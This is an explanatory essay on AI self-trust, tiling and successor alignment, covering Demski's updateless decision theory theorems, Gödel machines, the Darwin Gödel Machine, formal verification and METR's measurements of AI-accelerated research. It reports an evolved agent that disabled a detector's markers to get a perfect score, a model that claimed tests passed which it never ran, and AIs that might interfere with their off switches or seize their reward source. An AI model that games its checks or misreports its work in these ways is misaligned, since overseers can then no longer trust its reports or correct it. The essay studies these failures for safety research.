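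Logical inductors satisfy an averaged form of Reflection, in which today's credence comes to equal the expected value of a later one. A reasoner can meet this condition without trusting its later self. For example, it might have a credence of 0.5 in a statement and be sure that its later credence will be 0 if the statement is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later credence is 0.5, but it thinks its later self will be wrong either way.

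The paper's self-trust theorem rules this out. In rough form, for a statement $\varphi$ and a probability $p$,

$$P_{\text{now}}(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero over time". If a logical inductor learns that it will later be more than 95% confident of a statement, its credence rises to at least about 0.95, even if it now thinks the statement unlikely. A related theorem covers estimates of quantities as well as credences in statements. Together they come close to Total Trust with the later self as the expert, and they do not assume logical omniscience.

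The rough form is false for some sentences. One example is a sentence $L$ stating that the reasoner's credence in $L$ tomorrow will be below 0.5. If the reasoner learns that tomorrow's credence will be 0.5 or more, it can see that $L$ is false and should give it a credence of 0. The exact theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp cut-off at $p$ with a gradual one, so that a later credence barely above $p$ counts only in part. The inductor's credence in $L$ settles so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Its credence in $L$ is very low conditional on tomorrow's credence being exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 conditional on tomorrow's being extremely close to 0.5.

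These guarantees hold only in the long run. If someone replaced a logical inductor's credences on day 23 with nonsense, it would still meet the definition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* also states that the bounds on how soon the guarantees take effect are poor. And a logical inductor only forms beliefs and does not choose actions, so the theorem leaves open whether an agent that acts would choose not to modify itself.

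### Trust as having no wish to modify

Demski and colleagues build their definition of trust on that question. A trustor trusts a trustee if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the trustee. Each party is an "agent-moment", an agent at the moment of a single decision, so yesterday's self and today's self count as two parties, just as a person and a machine do. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones with respect to changes that could remove those properties.

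This differs from Total Trust. Alice, the overconfident weather forecaster, was worth 90 cents a day to a trustor who let her decide about a bet on rain. The same trustor would change Alice so that she accepted the bet only when certain, which would raise the gain to $1.40 a day. So the trustor prefers Alice's decisions to her own, but does not trust Alice in the new sense if that change is available. Trust in this sense always depends on which changes are available, so the trustor would trust Alice if every available change made her decisions worse.

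The 2025 paper uses the definition in four ways. One is to check whether a safety property will last across an AI system and its successors. Another, for agents in general, is to test theories of rational choice, since a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it brings about, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box holds 1,000 dollars. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the money is already in place. But an agent that follows the theory and could rewrite itself before the prediction would make itself take only the closed box.

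When a human is the trustor and an AI is the trustee, the question becomes the alignment problem of whether people who built an AI to a certain design would have reason to wish it were different. When the AI is the trustor and the human is the trustee, the question becomes corrigibility. A corrigible AI does not want to prevent people from modifying it or shutting it down, encourage them to do so, or manipulate them in any other way. Under the definition, such an AI trusts the human.

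This gives corrigibility a place in the theory, which it lacked in 2018, when Demski and Garrabrant listed it under robust delegation without saying how it fitted. It also shows how demanding corrigibility is. An AI has no reason to interfere with its off switch if it believes that its operator presses it only when stopping is best by the AI's own goals. If it believes that the operator often presses the switch by mistake, it has a reason to interfere, and the more it knows that the operator doesn't, the more often it will think the operator is mistaken.

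A desirable property rarely tiles by itself. An agent might keep a rule against harming people only because of how it reasons about its future, and if it would change that reasoning, it may drop the rule too. Demski and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent's whole design tiles.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Their candidate is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Counterfactual mugging again motivates the choice, because an agent that updates wants to bind its later self in that problem and an updateless agent has no need to. In their version, a predictor called Omega asks for 10 dollars if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays 100 dollars to an agent that would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is 45 dollars.

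Threats raise the same difficulty for agents that update. A country that always does whatever is best from now on will not retaliate after an attack if doing so would leave it worse off, so its threat to retaliate deters nobody. An updateless agent would retaliate if, before the attack, it would have wanted to commit to doing so.

Dai proposed two versions. Let $o$ be an observation, $a$ an action, and $\pi$ a policy, which assigns an action to every observation. The agent's own policy is $\pi^*$, and the expected values use its original prior:

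$$\text{UDT 1.0:}\quad \pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\, E[\,U \mid \pi^*(o) = a\,] \qquad\qquad \text{UDT 1.1:}\quad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, E[\,U \mid \pi^* = \pi\,]$$

"Arg max" means the option with the highest value. Version 1.0 picks the best response to one observation at a time, while version 1.1 picks the whole policy at once.

A game with two buttons shows how versions 1.0 and 1.1 differ. An experimenter asks the agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these rules throughout. Version 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green twice. Version 1.0 considers each press separately. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion,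 whatever it does on this one. Then red is worth 0.8 × 5, or 4 dollars, and green is worth 0.2 × 10, or 2 dollars, so it presses red. It does the same on the other occasion and ends up with 5 dollars.

Both versions are updateless, but only version 1.1 is sure to coordinate with itself, and doing so requires an enormous search through whole policies.

### Theorems 1 and 2

The theorems concern actions by which an agent changes its own later behaviour. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but does not alter the agent. For example, instead of rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot can make the same movements while leaving the circuits intact. It can then choose to do whatever the rewiring would have forced it to do.

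Theorem 1 covers version 1.1 and needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which says that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. This allows a world to punish agents for walking east, because an agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since a world could otherwise punish every agent that left itself unmodified.

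In the proof, every policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. The two are equally good by Policy Fairness, so no self-modifying policy can be better than all the others. But a single calculation has chosen everything the agent will ever do, so no part of the agent has to trust any other part. This conflicts with Vinge's principle, which requires trust in a later self whose actions the agent cannot work out in advance.

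Version 1.0 is more promising because it decides one thing at a time while uncertain about the rest. Theorem 2 shows that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination. Policy Coordination requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy, considered separately, also looks at least as good as the agent's corresponding action. The button game violates this condition because pressing green twice is a better policy than pressing red twice, but switching only one press to green looks worse.

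Suppose the robot did prefer to solder. By Policy Fairness, a policy of going through the motions and then behaving the same way would be equally good overall. By Policy Coordination, going through the motions would look at least as good as soldering, which contradicts the supposed preference. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result too. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, and the proof doesn't explain why it should think so.

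### Theorem 3

The third theorem also covers version 1.0, but here the agent reasons about how it will decide. Emmy, who manages a reservoir, offers an illustration. On Monday she can survey the river, or she can spend the day rewiring herself so that she will open the gate on Tuesday. Her expected utilities are:

| Monday | Opens the gate on Tuesday | Keeps it shut on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys the river | 10 | 2 |
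| Goes through the motions of rewiring | 8 | 0 |

If Emmy thinks her Tuesday self is equally likely to open the gate or keep it shut, surveying is worth 6. Rewiring guarantees 8, so she will rewire. The theorem gives conditions under which she will not. The proof compares rewiring with the best alternative in six steps:

1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as going through the motions and then opening the gate, which is 8. This is Fine-Grained Fairness. The comparison is this simple because of a further assumption, Limited Self-Modification, which says that a self-modification changes only one response, and never the one being made now, and cannot force further self-modifications.
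2. Given that the gate opens on Tuesday, the best Monday action without rewiring is worth at least as much as the motions. Here it is surveying, worth 10.
3. Letting Tuesday's action vary as well cannot lower the best figure. The best pair of actions is surveying and opening, still worth 10.
4. Now replace "Emmy opens the gate" with the description "Emmy does whatever belongs to the best pair". Faith in Joint Argmax says that, given this description, she expects at least as much as the best pair is actually worth, so at least 10.
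5. Replace that description with "Emmy does whatever looks best on Tuesday considered by itself". Action Coordination says that she is certain the two descriptions pick out the same action.
6. Drop the description altogether. Knowledge of Decision Procedure says that Emmy is certain she follows UDT 1.0, so hearing that she will do whatever looks best on Tuesday tells her nothing new.

This leaves the plain expected utility of the best Monday action without rewiring, which is therefore at least 10. Rewiring gives 8, so it is no better.

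Emmy has to know how she will choose her Tuesday action, which Vinge's principle allows, but she doesn't have to know that the action will be opening the gate. Action Coordination still excludes the button game, where the press that looks best by itself may not be part of the best pair. But it is less restrictive than an assumption in an earlier version of the proof that learning about one decision never changes the best choice in another. That assumption would exclude most planning. For instance, baking is a good idea only after buying flour.

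### Knowing the value of a move before the move

Demski and colleagues see step 4 as the main weakness. Faith in Joint Argmax requires Emmy to know abstractly that the best action achieves the best value, and also to expect at least the correct number for that value. They compare the second requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

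Suppose there are a thousand settings for the gate, and rewiring now costs nothing. When Emmy considers setting 412 in particular, she assigns it an expected utility of 10. She hasn't compared the settings, so she doesn't know this is the highest. When she considers Tuesday's choice, she cautiously guesses 8. Locking in setting 412 then looks better by 2 than leaving the decision open, so she rewires, even though her Tuesday self would have compared the settings and chosen 412 anyway. Similarly, a good chess player may be confident of finding a strong move without being able to value it correctly beforehand.

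The assumption also puts no upper limit on her confidence. If Emmy expects Tuesday's choice to be worth 50, she easily satisfies it, and by the theorem she will leave herself alone. An agent that greatly overrates its later judgement can therefore meet the theorem's conditions for being content with itself. Anyone hoping to preserve a safety property might welcome that contentment, but it is no evidence that the later judgement is good.

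The model also assumes that self-modifications always work as intended. Demski and colleagues expect to relax the Limited Self-Modification assumption a great deal, but not entirely for agents that learn, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The proof involves expectations about expectations, which ordinary probability theory handles badly. A 2013 framework by Christiano and colleagues can handle them, though no real computer could run it. The theorems do not yet apply to a human relying on an AI, because they assume that the same prior and utility function govern every decision. The paper presents the theorems as mathematical sketches, with "a long way to go" before they yield practical advice.

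### Agents that have not finished thinking

Most of these weaknesses arise because the theory lacks an account of what Demski and colleagues call computational uncertainty, an agent's uncertainty about the results of its own calculations. They start from logical induction. Ordinary Dutch book arguments suppose that the bookie knows exactly what the agent knows, but it is unclear what the agent knows when it could work out more by thinking longer. Logical induction requires only that nobody can easily exploit the agent.

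An updateless agent does what its earliest self would have wanted, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to act as though it had updated whenever that is to its advantage. Their example is counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias. Every possible bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent 20 demonstration tosses. If all 20 land heads, the chance of heads on the real toss is 21/22.

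- If Omega bases its decision on what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, paying makes sense only when the chance of heads is below 10/11. Here paying would lose 5 dollars on average, so the agent should refuse.
- If Omega bases its decision on how likely the agent is to pay across all the demonstrations it might have seen, the agent should pay, just as with a fair coin.

The same updateless theory gives both answers because it takes evidence into account exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but nobody has worked out how.

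Part of the trouble is that thinking produces no observations in the usual sense. An agent that reflects for an hour may change its mind without having seen anything new. Demski and colleagues therefore let a policy depend on the agent's entire state of belief. This creates a problem of size, because a logical inductor has credences in only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement that lists all of tomorrow's credences is far longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work, added rules for such large statements. The main one is that if $Q$ is a complete list of credences for some later day, then

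$$P_{\text{today}}(\varphi \mid \text{my credences that day are } Q) = Q(\varphi)$$

This is van Fraassen's Reflection applied to a whole state of belief, and it makes each change of mind a Bayesian update. But an agent that is certain its credences will never change also satisfies the rules, and any change of mind it does have is one it had considered impossible. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete. They conjecture that a few further rules would let UDT 1.0 work in this setting, and expect any resulting theorems to be more realistic but still "woefully unrealistic".

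In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*. The 2025 theorems treat self-modifying actions as a special class with certain effects. In the follow-up, the agent instead assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the situation of an embedded agent, which might damage itself while doing something unrelated, and Demski calls it an incremental improvement. Demski also hopes to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a theory that allows an agent's basic concepts to change, which the 2025 theorems do not cover.

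Abram Demski's MATS page, which invites researchers to work with him in 2026, describes an agent's trust in itself as the simpler case, though "already difficult". It adds that there are still "fundamental unknowns" in how to argue that one agent can trust another.

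## Programs that modify themselves: tests in place of proofs, from 2025

While theorists looked for conditions under which an agent would choose not to modify itself, engineers began building programs that rewrite their own code and then run the result to test it. The idea of a self-rewriting program is older than the language models that made it practical, and the original version did not allow experiments.

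### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part works on whatever problem the machine has to solve, and may do so badly at first. The other searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function takes into account expected future reward and computation time, including the time spent searching for proofs.

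The searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that making the rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the change immediately. The change can replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

Under this rule, the machine can pass up an improvement, because leaving the code alone lets it keep searching for a better one. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected utility from 100 to 110, but further searching would find one that raises it to 130, less 5 for the time spent searching. Leaving the code alone then has an expected utility of 125, so the machine should wait. Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its method of search.

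The machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, and a real machine has limited time and memory for finding proofs. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry anyone, since people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. The Löbian obstacle is another difficulty.

The machine judges each rewrite by its present utility function, so it has the same reason to keep its goal as Dewey's observation-utility agent does, but the goal may still be a bad one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of the input are both 1. A machine with this goal would accept a provably effective plan for seizing the source of those bits, just as AIXI would seize its reward button.

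### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with experiment, arguing that nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in the setting it was tuned for but confuse the agent in another.

Each of their agents consists of a language model, which never changes, and a program around it that supplies instructions and tools. Agents can edit only the surrounding program. The system works as follows:

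1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which can run commands, view files and replace whole files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score makes an agent more likely to be the parent and having many children makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test problems, proposes one new feature and writes it into its code. The result is a child.
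4. The system tests the child on 10 coding problems. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The system then picks another parent.

These numbers of problems are for SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks for changes to existing Python projects. A second benchmark, Polyglot, mostly asks for new code in a single file, in several languages. Each run lasted 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues then tried the best agents on the other benchmark and with other language models:

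| Test | Starting agent, % solved | Best evolved agent, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

The agents had, for instance, given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and let a model choose the best. Keeping weak agents mattered, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest version, one bad change made every later improvement harder. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the agents were also getting better at modifying themselves.

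People had fixed the rule for choosing parents, and no agent could edit it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems with looser limits, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's rule, under which a change is worth whatever it eventually leads to.

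### What a test score leaves out

In the theory of robust delegation, the trustor usually has to approve a successor before it exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead builds the successor first and tests it in a sealed environment, so there are results to judge it by. The gains on unfamiliar benchmarks and models are good evidence that the new abilities are real.

The score is still a proxy for the ability to self-modify. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that solves more coding problems will also be better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. Scores are also noisy, and the optimizer's curse predicts that an agent selected for its high score will tend to do worse on a broader test. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 problems used to select it but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, whereas the starting agent did about equally well on both.

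A separate experiment produced a worse failure. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result. In one log it described six passing tests that it had never run. Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to fix this over 150 rounds. Their program put special markers around the record of every real tool call, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a call. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding imitated calls and up to one more for using tools every time the program consulted the model.

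One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, and its lineage had tried methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another, node 114, reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the detector found nothing even though the model still invented tool calls. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. They had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code, and they found that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see that code.

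A comment in node 114's code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, so the agent may not have meant to cheat. Either way, a high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent.

Scores are even less informative about goals. Two agents that write equally good code would get the same score even if one of them would resist being switched off, and the loop would treat them alike. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the fixed language model probably carries most of an agent's dispositions from parent to child, but nothing in the loop makes untested ones tile. If each modification had a 2% chance of removing a safeguard that no problem tests, only about 36% of lineages would still have it after 50 successive modifications.

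Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern, warning that the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations" if benchmarks miss something important. They found no harmful behavior in their agents, which ran under time limits and left a full history of code changes for people to review. They suggest adding safety to the score, or adding a part that the system cannot modify, which evaluates the rest and can halt it. Adding safety to the score creates another proxy that agents could game, as node 114 did. A part the agents cannot modify is more promising, since node 114 got its perfect score by editing code the detector relied on.

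### Changes that carry proofs

Proofs could still help if they had to establish less than a general improvement. Since the 1980s, researchers have built programming languages in which a running program can change its own interpreter, the software that runs it. Nobody could reason reliably about such programs, and the field moved on to safer techniques. Amin argues that the idea is worth revisiting because language models can now propose a change along with a proof, and a small trusted program can check the proof.

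Her scheme has three components. The substrate is the system that changes, the proposer suggests a change and gives evidence for it, and the gate checks the evidence. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody has to trust it.

In her main example, the substrate is an interpreter for a language that puts the operation first, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. The proposed change lets a number in that first position multiply the numbers after it, so (2 3 4) gives 24. The proposer attaches a proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that everything the interpreter could already do still gives the same result. The proof checker Lean verifies the proof, and the gate lets the change through. The gate refuses another change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6, so no valid proof can exist.

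The interpreter remains a conservative extension of the original, however many changes the gate admits. A program can change the gate's rules, but only with the approval of another gate one level up. The core of the proof checker stays fixed, so the program never has to prove that its own proof system is reliable, a step that Löb's theorem blocks.

The Gödel machine has to prove that a change is an improvement, while Amin's interpreter has to prove only that existing results stay the same. The second proof is much easier to find, but the rule protects bad behavior along with good, so it would refuse a bug fix that alters a result the program already gives. Amin allows for other rules, such as requiring a change to meet a written specification. A rule that every real tool call must leave a marker would have stopped node 114, and that rule can be stated exactly, since it concerns only what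 the code does.

### Which properties a proof can cover

Until recently, proofs about ordinary software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor runs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

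OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news item, describes a project that converted each library's existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test program fail, whereas a test can try only some of those inputs. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

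These proofs mostly establish memory safety, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A memory-safe program can still fail to do its job. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. It could do this because people had already written down what a correct zlib program does.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of Runtime Verification argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. In their example, an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one of Anthropic's software toolkits, which led to 16 sets of fixes. This was an excellent way to find bugs, but it did not settle whether the toolkit was correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

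For delegation, the problem is again that the trustor has difficulty stating its goals. Nobody has a formal specification of "this successor wants what I want", or knows which features of a language model's billions of parameters such a specification would refer to. But proofs can cover the ordinary software around a model, such as the sealed environment in which a new agent runs or the code that records its actions. Such proofs would make it harder for a successor to corrupt its own test, but they would not show what the successor was trying to do.

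### AI systems that help build their successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the program around a fixed model. At the leading AI companies, AI systems also help develop the next models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure how much they help. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff.

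METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it now, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

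A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026) works this out in rough steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

- Models improve through better software and through more computing power. If software alone causes the doubling, it must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
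- Better software takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

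People still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". Cotra likewise describes human researchers who get ten days' work done in one. If they spend no more time each day on checking than before, each result gets a tenth as much checking, unless they delegate some of it to AI as well.

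METR's main measure has the same limitation as the Darwin Gödel Machine's score. It tracks performance on tasks with clear answers, so it shows that each model is more capable than the last but not whether its goals are the same. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

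Humans may not keep their share of the work for long. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

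## Where the three cases differ, and what treating them as one gained and lost

In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant treated keeping one's own goals and building a successor that shares them as the same task. They contrasted this "fundamental problem" with the "narrow problem humans currently face" of building an AI that does what people want. Even if one standard of success covers every case, the trustor's position varies greatly from case to case. The table describes that position for AI systems that are neural networks, like today's.

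| | An AI improving itself | An AI building a successor | People relying on an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the trustor copy its goals without stating them? | Yes, if the change leaves alone whatever holds them | Only by copying its whole network | No |
| Do the two share concepts? | Mostly, until learning changes them | Probably many, if similar training produced both | Some, through human language |
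| Can the trustor inspect and test the trustee? | It can test a changed copy first | It can test, and may find a similar network easier to read | They can test what they are able to judge |
| How large is the step? | Usually small | Small or large | Larger with each generation, since people's abilities change little |
| Could the trustee have aims of its own? | Only if a change creates them | Yes | Yes |
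| Who decides what the trustee is like? | In theory, the AI | At present, its developers | Its developers |

### Copying a goal

An agent whose goal is a line of code can copy that line without understanding it, but people who build an AI have no such line to copy.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI building a successor is not as well placed as an AI improving itself. Salib, a law professor, imagines an AI trained with an objective function that scored it on the paperclips it made. The AI could copy that function into a successor, but this might create a rival. Suppose there are 100 tonnes of steel, and the AI alone has time to use 60. With an equally fast copy, it uses only 50, and the copy uses the other 50. The copy is a great help if the AI wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, but if the AI wants to make as many as possible itself, it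 loses 10 tonnes' worth. Salib expects trained AIs to care about their own output, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere.

The two systems could share a single function, which would remove the rivalry. But the AI may not care about the function at all. Training rewards anything that goes along with a high score, so a system can come to value that instead of the function, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest took one key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key earned more reward. When researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

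The paperclip maker might likewise have come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same function, the successor may find that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the original function, but an AI that cares about bending would see it as a waste of metal.

Such an AI would have to copy its actual values, but training has spread them across billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is "roughly as hard" for an AI as aligning an AI is for people.

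If so, an AI that trains a successor has more in common with people building an AI than with an agent keeping its own goals. The 2018 article instead calls training a successor a harder version of the self-trust problem. For a trained AI, the most important distinction is whether a change alters the network. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not change its network, but an AI that retrains its own could lose its goals as easily as one that trains a new network from scratch.

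Salib considers faster hardware a relatively safe improvement. But an emulated human brain running at very high speed would find ordinary objects frustratingly slow to handle, and might end up with different priorities from the person it copied. Getting better hardware could also mean building a chip factory, which would give people a chance to notice.

### Shared concepts

A trustor can check a trustee more easily if the two think in similar terms. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay disputing Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certain catastrophe, suggests that AIs may be better than people at interpreting other AIs, since they might "think" in the same language. A commenter on Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that an AI researcher, unlike a human one, can run and partly understand the process that created it.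 Since that process has just produced an AI with the researcher's goals, a slight variation on it will probably produce another with similar goals.

These advantages are plausible but unproven, and similarity has a drawback. If both systems learned the same mistake, the older one would not catch it in the newer one. The same recipe would also reproduce any goals that people failed to notice in the first AI.

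People are harder to serve than the initial agent in the 2018 article, which at least has goals of some definite kind. John Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, argues that this is because humans are embedded agents too. If an AI learns what its operator wants from what the operator types, it may mistake a cat walking across the keyboard for an instruction. A filter for cats may also throw out some confusing but important messages from the operator. Better devices than keyboards would help, but nothing in the world corresponds exactly to a person's output.

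Wentworth also finds the problem of self-trust within the human case. People sometimes drink because they want to lose their inhibitions, and an AI that ignores whatever they want while drunk overrides a choice they made while sober. Others make a binding promise, then change their values and regret it. An AI that serves such a person has to decide how much weight to give the earlier self's wishes, which is a question about delegation between two versions of the same person.

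One reply was that this needs no formal theory, because any AI capable enough to matter will have common sense, and people already know from common sense to ignore the cat. Wentworth answered that an AI whose objective is to satisfy whatever comes from the keyboard has no reason to use its common sense to ignore the cat, even if it knows that a cat typed the message. The person who made the reply agreed, and hoped to train systems that do not pursue a fixed objective so literally. That would still leave the cases where common sense gives no clear answer, like the binding promise.

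### Small steps

People's abilities change slowly, so the gap between them and AI grows with each generation, but an AI that builds its successor need not face a large gap. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, each generation has to align only a slightly more capable one, and people have to get only the first step right.

The essay explains how a weaker system could still judge a stronger one. Suppose some agents can reliably do research projects that would take a person 12 months, and developers want an agent that can do 24-month projects. The 12-month agents could gather difficult forecasting questions from historical records, withhold the answers, and train the new agent to predict them. They would know the right answers even though they could not have worked them out themselves. Many 12-month agents could also work together to check one 24-month project.

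Dividing the gap reduces the risk only if small steps are much safer than large ones. Let the whole gap have size 1, and suppose that crossing it in one step fails 40% of the time. If the chance of failure grows with the square of the step's size, ten equal steps fail 0.4% of the time each, or about 4% of the time altogether:

$$1 - (1 - 0.4 \times 0.1^2)^{10} \approx 0.04$$

If the chance of failure is proportional to the step's size, each step fails 4% of the time and the total chance of failure is about 34%, so most of the benefit is gone. Any risk that is the same for every handover, however small the gap, adds up as the number of steps grows. Nobody knows which pattern holds for the goals of AI systems.

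A commenter objected that the plan needs a competent overseer at the start, which people lack. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to appear to hold a ball because the graders couldn't tell the difference from their camera angle. The commenter fears that arguments about whether an alignment plan will work could likewise fool their human judges. People can test forecasts about past events by withholding the known outcomes, but they have no known answer to check when the question is whether an AI will still follow instructions once it has more power.

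The essay's author replies that AIs that do more work also do more checking. The author also thinks that an agent trained to follow instructions on one-year research projects might well keep following them on similar projects, even if nobody would trust it with an army. This is a fair point about the first step, but the later steps still depend on whether instruction-following carries over from easier tasks to harder ones.

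The essay also quotes an objection from Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that a human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to use until somebody had. The author thinks that many reliable agents of moderate ability would be enough. The disagreement is partly about how hard the remaining research is, which neither side can measure.

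### Trustees with aims of their own

An agent's later self gets new aims only if a change creates them, but a separate trustee may have its own, different aims from the start and reasons to hide them. Debate and similar methods therefore matter much more for people supervising an AI than for an agent making small edits to a program it understands.

Whether it is good to solve the problem of building a successor also depends on whose goals count. *Successor alignment* (elifland and niplav, 2025) uses that name for the problem an AI must solve to build a more capable successor "aligned to itself", meaning to the AI that builds it. If that AI has goals that people would reject, its success is a disaster for everyone else. In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that a model had sometimes reasoned about how its behaviour in training would shape later models.

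Corrigibility fits awkwardly into a unified theory. Someone working on self-trust wants an AI's goals to last, whereas someone worried about having given an AI the wrong goals wants people to be able to change them. The two aims are compatible if the lasting goals include accepting correction, but a method that preserved whatever goals an AI happened to have would make the problem harder for humans delegating to an AI.

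### Would an AI hesitate?

If building a smarter successor is risky for people, it may be risky for an AI too. The usual argument is that an AI would improve itself whenever it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Joshua Gans disputed this with economic models, but Salib notes that his models rest on two debatable assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrow systems specialized in gaining power, and that it cannot solve the alignment problem.

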